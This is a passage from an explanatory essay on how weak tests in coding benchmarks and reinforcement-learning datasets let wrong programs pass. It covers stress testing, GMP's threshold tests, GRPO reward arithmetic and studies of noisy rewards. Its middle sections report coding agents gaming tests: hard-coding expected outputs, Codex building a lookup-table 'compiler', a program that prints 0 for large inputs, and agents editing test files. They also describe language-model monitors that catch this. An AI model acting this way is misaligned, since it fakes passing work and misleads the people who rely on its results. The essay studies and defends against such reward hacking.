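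A wider range of values defeats this table, because there are 328 billion lists of five numbers from −100 to 100. It does nothing against the following program, which needs no stored answers:

```python
def optimized(a):
    if len(a) <= 10:
        return brute(a)
    return 0
```

This program uses the oracle's method at sizes where the oracle is fast enough, and prints 0 for anything longer. A separate timing run won't catch it either, since printing 0 takes almost no time. It could also pass the tests that He and colleagues generate for problems without an accepted solution. If their small inputs have at most ten numbers, the program gets them right, and the one large test accepts any output that arrives in time.

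### Testing both sides of a switch

The switch may be in a library, without the contestant knowing. `std::sort` accepts a comparison function that returns true if its first argument belongs before its second. Writing `<=` instead of `<` makes the function return true for equal elements too, which C++ forbids. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* shows a program with a faulty comparison function that, with LLVM's version of `std::sort`, works on 30 elements but can crash on 31. Quicksort moves along the list while the function returns true, and relies on an equal element to stop it. With `<=`, it can run past the end of the list. Programmers at Google had tested such functions, but only on short lists.

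*Why Runtime error?* (lequydon, 2025) describes a Codeforces submission with this mistake. It crashed on test 49, and the site accepted it after lequydon removed the equal sign. lequydon did not trace the crash to the length of a list, but a stress test with at most ten numbers would probably have missed it. A few lists of 40 equal numbers are a better test, and the brute-force solution to the largest-sum problem can handle them because a list of 40 has only 820 runs.

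If the threshold is in the contestant's own program, the contestant can lower it, as with the block size of 450 earlier. Changing the 10 in the program above to 2 makes it print 0 for every list of three or more numbers, so the stress test stops almost at once. Similarly, an option in GMP's *configure.ac*, the file that controls how the library is compiled, selects minimal thresholds for testing. In that build, GMP stops using the schoolbook method at 8 machine words and switches to its fastest algorithm for huge numbers at 200 words, or about 3,850 decimal digits with 64-bit words. The developers note in a comment that the thresholds could be lower still.

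Finding and lowering thresholds in the code is impractical for a dataset builder who has to grade thousands of programs, but choosing input sizes on both sides of a known or likely threshold requires no change to the program. A test from GMP (2008) does this for two-by-two matrices whose entries are large numbers. Multiplying two such matrices takes eight multiplications with the plain method and seven with Strassen's, which is faster for larger entries. The test makes 1,000 comparisons with the plain method, drawing each matrix's entry size at random from 1 to 2 + 2T, where T is the threshold. If T is 20, 23 of the 42 possible sizes reach the threshold. However, the plain method calls GMP's own fast multiplication, so a bug there could make both results wrong in the same way.

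GMP's *toom shared* (2009) tests that multiplication separately. It calls one fast routine directly, skipping the code that chooses between algorithms, and compares its product with that of a simple reference routine for 2,000 pairs of numbers of up to 1,024 words. To keep short numbers common, it first picks a random upper limit, roughly a power of two, and then a size below it. It also fills the memory on either side of the result with random values and checks that they haven't changed, which catches a routine that writes outside the space for its result even if the product is right.

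A contestant can do the same by putting the fast branch in its own function and calling it on short lists. However, the function may then receive inputs that the whole program would never send it. If it fails on a list of one number but the program only uses it for lists of more than ten, the failure may not matter. GMP's test uses only sizes that each routine can handle. In a discussion of a very slow case on GMP's developer mailing list, Niels accepted the delay because the caller had chosen an unsuitable internal routine, but still wanted the result to be correct.

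Dataset builders can fix this most directly by comparing a program's outputs on large inputs with those of an accepted solution. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) gives a model the problem statement and a trusted reference solution, and asks for up to 50 valid inputs, ranging from a single element to the maximum size. A program fails on an input if the reference finishes normally but the program prints something else, crashes or runs out of time. The program that prints 0 whenever it is given more than ten numbers fails on the first large input whose answer is not 0.

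Without an accepted solution, the builder can sometimes make a small input longer without changing its answer. For lists of numbers from −3 to 3, the builder can add 100,000 copies of −3 at each end. Extending a run into these copies only lowers its sum. A run made up only of copies has a sum of at most −3, and the short list's largest sum is never below −3. The brute-force answer for the short list is therefore also correct for the long one. Such inputs expose the program that prints 0, but they test the fast algorithm much less thoroughly than varied large inputs do.

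### Stored answers in programs written by models

Anthropic (2025) describes both kinds of shortcut in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In a passage that Taucher (2025) quotes in an online discussion, Anthropic distinguishes hard-coding, where a program directly outputs the expected values, from special-casing, where the program isn't general enough. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had tended to do both.

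*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a small example. The function receives a list and a string, and the apparent task is to return a tuple with the string added at the end. The model reasoned that it only had to handle two cases. It wrote one `if` branch for `["WEB", "is"]` and another for `["We", "are"]`, each returning a fixed answer without using the string. The function passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

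*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger table. In this study, coding agents had to build 30 substantial programs, such as databases and compilers. They could run a visible set of tests but not a held-out one. For a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up the source code in this table and produced a program that printed the stored output.

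The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure chose the table because it ranked candidates by their scores on the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. Agents more often wrote features that worked separately but failed in combination.

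The best evidence from contest problems comes from Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025). They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, with a time limit of ten minutes each. The agents could read and edit the test file, which omitted 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. Nine problems had faulty tests, which either accepted only one of several right answers or broke the rules in the problem statement.

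Gabor and colleagues counted a program as hardcoded if it stored answers or read them from the test file. They used a separate category, "heuristic", for programs with a real method that works only on some inputs. One of these, by Claude Code, used brute force on small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, just like the program above. Converted from percentages to numbers of programs, the results for all three agents are:

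| Kind of program | Passed all tests | Failed only held-out tests | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded, 145 ordinary problems | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hardcoded, 9 problems with faulty tests | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Heuristic, 145 ordinary problems | 3 | 3 | 25 |

On the ordinary problems, the held-out tests exposed both hardcoded programs that had passed the visible tests, but only three of the six heuristic programs. The held-out tests were drawn at random from the same set as the visible ones, so a method that fits the whole set can pass both. Gabor and colleagues blame the three misses on a poor choice of tests in LiveCodeBench.

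Faulty tests also made hardcoding far more common. The agents hardcoded answers in 4 of 435 attempts at ordinary problems (about 1%) and in 9 of 27 attempts at problems with faulty tests (33%). In one problem with a faulty test, any pair (A, 1) is a correct answer for the input 1, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). A correct program has almost no chance of printing that pair unless someone has hardcoded it.

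Stored values can be harmless. For a problem with decimal answers, Claude's program calculated the right result, checked whether it was close to one of several known values, and if so printed that value with the number of decimals the test required. A checker that accepted small numerical differences would have made this unnecessary.

Gabor and colleagues also had language models read the finished programs to detect reward hacking, which worked better than held-out tests. On the ordinary problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. The sample had only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, which here includes hardcoded answers and altered tests but not heuristic programs.

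The three agents used models from 2025. In a second experiment with more models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reward hacking became less common among Anthropic's reasoning models as they got better at solving the problems. It may have moved to harder problems that the benchmark does not include. Anthropic's own figures, which Gabor and colleagues cite from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also show a decline. On coding tasks chosen because they invite shortcuts, held-out tests caught shortcuts in 5% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts, and a classifier flagged 14%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%. The gap between 5% and 14% could mean that the held-out tests missed many shortcuts, but Anthropic published few details about how the classifier works.

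Reading the code can also help an auditor choose tests. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, compares the constants in a program with the values in its tests. A person then has to review each match, because a 0 or a standard error message may appear in both by chance. If a branch applies only to an exact test input, the auditor changes that input slightly and runs the program again. For the largest-sum problem, the auditor could change [3, −4, 5, 1] to [3, −4, 5, 2], which raises the answer from 6 to 7. A program that stored only the first answer would fail. The program that uses brute force up to ten numbers would pass, so the auditor also has to try a list of more than ten.

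## What test errors do in reinforcement learning

A wrong verdict can do more harm in training than in an evaluation, because the model learns from it. How strongly training reinforces a program depends on the verdicts on the other programs the model wrote for the same problem.

### One wrong verdict among eight programs

Most open reasoning models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe in their survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. The model writes a group of programs for one problem, often eight, and the tests give each a reward. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each program:

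advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a program more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If one program in eight passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The passing program then has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38.

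| Programs that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each passing program | Advantage of each failing program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none |

The formula is the same whether or not the verdicts are right. A wrong program gets +0.38 if it passes alongside six correct ones and +2.65 if it is the only one to pass, so training reinforces false positives most on problems that the model rarely solves. If one correct and one wrong program pass, both get the same +1.73.

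Such groups can be common. Suppose the tests pass 12% of wrong programs, as HardTests did with human submissions, and the model cannot yet solve the problem. If the errors were spread evenly, 64% of its groups of eight programs would contain at least one false positive.

False negatives have the opposite pattern. If all eight programs are correct and the tests reject one, that program gets −2.65. If only one program is correct and the tests reject it, all eight rewards are 0, and the model learns nothing from solving a hard problem.

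A wrong expected output can cause both errors at once. If the brute-force solution to the largest-sum problem counts the empty run, a list of only negative numbers makes every correct program fail, while a program that starts `best` at 0 passes. If only one program in the group has that bug, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and training teaches the model to make the mistake.

Variants of GRPO change the sizes of these effects. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a program that passes alone gets 0.875 and one that passes with three others gets 0.5. DAPO drops groups in which all the rewards are equal. When the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, using +1 and −1 as rewards instead of 1 and 0 makes no difference, because the division cancels the change of scale.

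### The same problems with different tests

He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B twice on about 5,000 problems that appear in both HardTests and TACO, once with each dataset's tests. Everything else was the same, including GRPO and the all-or-nothing reward. They took the version with the best validation reward in the first 100 steps of each run and tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

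They also tried rejection sampling, in which the model learns by imitating selected answers of its own. They sampled five answers for each of 4,989 problems and used HardTests to sort them into passing and failing ones. They then fine-tuned the model on one answer per problem. In the table, pass@1 is the share of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@10 is the share solved at least once in ten attempts.

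| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Reinforcement learning, TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Reinforcement learning, HardTests' tests | 39.42% | 64.76% |
| Imitating answers that failed | 34.00% | 54.92% |
| Imitating answers chosen at random | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Imitating answers that passed | 36.00% | 60.00% |

Reinforcement learning with TACO's tests made the model slightly worse at solving problems on the first attempt. Training with HardTests raised its first-attempt score by 0.94 percentage points, or about one problem in 105. The two trained models differ by 2.5 points, or fewer than three problems.

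The rejection-sampling results suggest that such differences mean little. Fine-tuning on a random mixture of passing and failing answers should give a result between those from fine-tuning on either kind alone, but it gave the lowest pass@1, 1.25 points below the failing answers. Even the passing answers lowered pass@1 by 2.5 points, so filtering reduced the damage from this kind of fine-tuning but did not remove it.

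The pass@10 result is stronger, since the model trained with HardTests solved 68 problems and the one trained with TACO solved 60. If the HardTests model solved the same 60 problems and eight more, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it solved twelve that the TACO model missed but missed four that the TACO model solved, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. There was also only one training run for each set of tests. The experiment supports the claim that better tests help, but gives only a rough idea of how much.

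Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning, then trained it with DAPO on the same problems, using either the CodeContests tests or their own from CodeContests+. Compared with the CodeContests tests, the better CodeContests+ tests raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. Each figure is an average over 15 answers per problem.

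These gains are small considering that the CodeContests tests reject nearly every program, right or wrong, for thousands of problems. The faulty tests may have done so little harm because DAPO drops any group in which every program fails, so those problems waste computing time but seldom teach the model anything wrong. The comparison also favored the new tests, because Wang and colleagues had selected problems for which those tests passed at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones.

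### Tests built from faulty programs

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a larger gain with tests that target likely mistakes. Their system, RobustTests, has a language model write faulty programs for each problem and keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. The model then writes inputs that should make these programs fail. As in CodeContests+, a validator checks the inputs and a reference solution supplies the outputs. The system then groups tests that catch the same faulty programs and picks tests from different groups, so the set covers many kinds of mistakes.

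They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 problems of medium difficulty for the model. Every method had about 40 tests per problem. One of the rival methods, CodeContests-O, revises its tests after running correct and incorrect solutions on them. The scores are percentages on LiveCodeBench:

| Tests used in training | Reward of 1 or 0 | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests method | 65.25 | – |
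| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 |
| Written directly by a language model | 65.75 | – |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21 | – |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02 | 67.21 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 |

The first three methods score within half a point of one another, even though tests that a model writes directly miss many slow programs. Either differences in test quality of this size hardly matter for a model this strong, or the measurement is too coarse to detect their effect. With the same reward, RobustTests scores 2.4 points higher than CodeContests+. The new tests alone and the selection step alone each added about 1.5 points.

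Partial credit helped with all three sets of tests that Zhang and colleagues tried it on. A program gets 1.1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it passes none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes. Suppose one of 40 tests has a wrong expected output. A correct program passes 39 tests and gets 0.0975, while seven wrong programs pass 20 tests each and get 0.05. Under the all-or-nothing rule, all eight would get 0. With partial credit, dividing by the standard deviation of the eight rewards magnifies the small difference, so the correct program gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if all the tests had been right.

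The drawback is that the least bad program also gets a large advantage when all eight are wrong. Partial credit is therefore most useful when tests often reject correct programs. Consistent with this, partial credit added 1.2 points without the validator and 0.6 with it.

The validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but a manual check found that about 10% of those it accepted were also invalid. If the invalid tests were spread evenly across problems, fewer than 2% of the problems would have had all 40 tests valid, and the model could hardly have learned from an all-or-nothing reward. The invalid tests were probably concentrated in a minority of problems.

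### Adding random errors on purpose

Datasets can differ in both false positives and false negatives, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of the two errors. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) separated them by reversing verdicts at random at chosen rates. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, with eight programs per group and five runs for each setting, then evaluated it on 594 other problems using correct verdicts.

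Their theory predicts the direction of learning from a single number:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J is the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass, which equals the difference between their average rewards. If J is positive, correct programs have the higher average advantage and become more common. If J is zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and if it is negative, wrong programs come to outnumber correct ones.

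| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model started at about 12.8%. It still improved when the tests rejected 70% of its correct programs, but it lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when J was only slightly below zero.

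False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. One reason is that when false positives let most programs pass, passing gives a program only a small advantage. If the model solved every problem with a probability of 12.8% and the tests were perfect, the average advantage of a correct program in a group of eight would be about 2.26 higher than that of a wrong one. The difference would fall to 0.75 with 70% false negatives and to 0.60 with 70% false positives.

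Rad and colleagues argue that random errors with a positive J slow learning but don't change the final result. Their runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the runs with noisy rewards would have caught up. In practice, a training run has a fixed budget, so slower learning means a weaker model.

By this measure, the existing datasets are good enough to learn from. The error rates that *AutoCode* reports for human submissions give a J of 0.46 for CodeContests, 0.62 for HardTests and 0.82 for AutoCode's own tests.

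Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training can tolerate many random errors. They used MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with three tests each, and trained Qwen3 8B on 374 of them. In their main experiment, they reversed the results of all the programs in a group together with probability p. The average reward on 90 other problems was 0.890 without errors. It stayed within one percentage point of that up to p = 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and fell sharply at 40% and above. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points.

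Reversing the results of a whole group is an unusually mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage, so reversing groups with probability p multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2p, which is 0.6 at p = 20%. If all eight programs in a group fail every test, reversing the results makes them all pass, and the advantages are still zero. Reversing the results of individual programs does more harm. If each program's result were reversed with a probability of 10%, 57% of groups with eight failing programs would have unequal rewards, and training would reinforce failures. In the experiment, 10% errors of this kind lowered the final reward from 0.884 to 0.863, although the second figure comes from only two runs.

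Tolerance for errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% with the verdicts reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

### Errors that repeat

Unlike these random errors, real test errors repeat. If no test contains a list of only negative numbers, the program that starts at 0 passes every time the model writes it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied such errors by training small models on 250 MBPP problems. One version of each model was trained on the three original tests per problem, and the other on about 105 extra tests per problem from another project. Zhang ran each version five times.

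During training, the original, weaker tests gave the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, rewards 8.4 percentage points higher than the stronger tests did. But on new problems, the two trained versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points, and the loss from the weaker tests was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Two other models, from different families, lost less than 1.5 points.

The weaker tests rewarded some wrong programs. In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the weaker tests failed the extra ones, so those programs received all the positive advantage. An audit found that about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty or too demanding. But the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training, and the untrained models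 already made the same mistakes.

This is reassuring only for short training on easy problems. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. The main model gained less than three points on new MBPP problems with either set of tests, so there was little improvement for bad tests to reduce.

Repeated errors do far more damage when the model can trigger them at will. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on arithmetic tasks by changing the grader. When the grader also accepted approximately right answers, nearly every answer earned the reward after about 50 steps and learning stalled. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under normal training, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the accepted phrase worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

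In contest problems, tests with only small inputs create a similar opportunity. A correct brute-force solution passes them and is easier for a model to write than a faster algorithm. Once all eight programs in a group use brute force, they all pass and their advantages are zero, so the group gives the model no training signal toward a faster algorithm. Performance will probably plateau rather than collapse, because the programs still have to give correct answers.

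A dataset with an average J of 0.6 may still contain many problems with a negative J, such as those whose expected outputs come from a misreading of the statement. On each of these problems, training pushes the model in the wrong direction. Random errors partly cancel out when the model sees a problem several times, but the errors on these problems do not.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude from the wider literature that an error's pattern matters more than its rate. They caution, however, that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family. Rewards assigned at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, though the model's original training data may have included benchmark problems.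 Until they settle this, a Qwen model's improvement with faulty tests is weak evidence that the faults are harmless.

### The cost of running the tests

A training step with 256 problems, eight programs per problem and 40 tests per problem needs about 82,000 program runs. In the selection that Chambon and colleagues used, an original CodeContests test takes 0.088 seconds on average. At that speed, the step takes two hours of processor time, or about half a minute on 250 processor cores. With 200 tests per problem, it takes ten hours of processor time.

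Large inputs take longer still. One in twenty of the large tests that Chambon and colleagues added takes at least 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.145 seconds for the original tests. A program that is too slow also uses up the whole time limit on each large test. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the system can stop at the first failure, so it makes sense to run the small tests first and reject most wrong programs with little compute. A reward based on the share of tests passed requires running every test.

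Wang and colleagues recommend fewer tests for training than for evaluation. Their comparison of CodeContests and CodeContests+ on human submissions took over 300 million program runs and a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

Choosing tests well can help more than adding more of them. RobustTests cut about 200 candidate tests per problem to 40, and choosing tests that catch different mistakes raised the final score by one point without increasing the number of tests. *Combinatorial Synthesis* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts with about 15 tests per problem. A model writes nearly correct solutions, and if any of them pass, it revises the test generator to catch them. This raises the average to 35 tests per problem.

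Input size is harder to limit because the slowest tests are often the ones that expose slow programs. Chambon and colleagues tried several rules for leaving tests out, based on how long human solutions take or how many characters the input and output contain. Counting characters requires no test runs, but a short input can still take a long time to process.

Time limits are reliable only if the computer runs programs at a steady speed. When Chambon and colleagues timed unchanged programs on the machines that were also training the model, their speed rankings against human solutions shifted by 41 percentile points on average. A correct program could exceed a time limit because the machine was busy, which would be another false negative. Chambon and colleagues moved the tests to a separate cluster.

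They also rewarded speed directly. With the original tests, adding running time to the reward raised the share of programs that were both correct and among the fastest 30% by only 0.6 percentage points. With larger tests, steadier timing and a reward for ranking well against human solutions, the share reached 30.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 13.7% after ordinary training for correctness. The share of correct programs stayed about the same.
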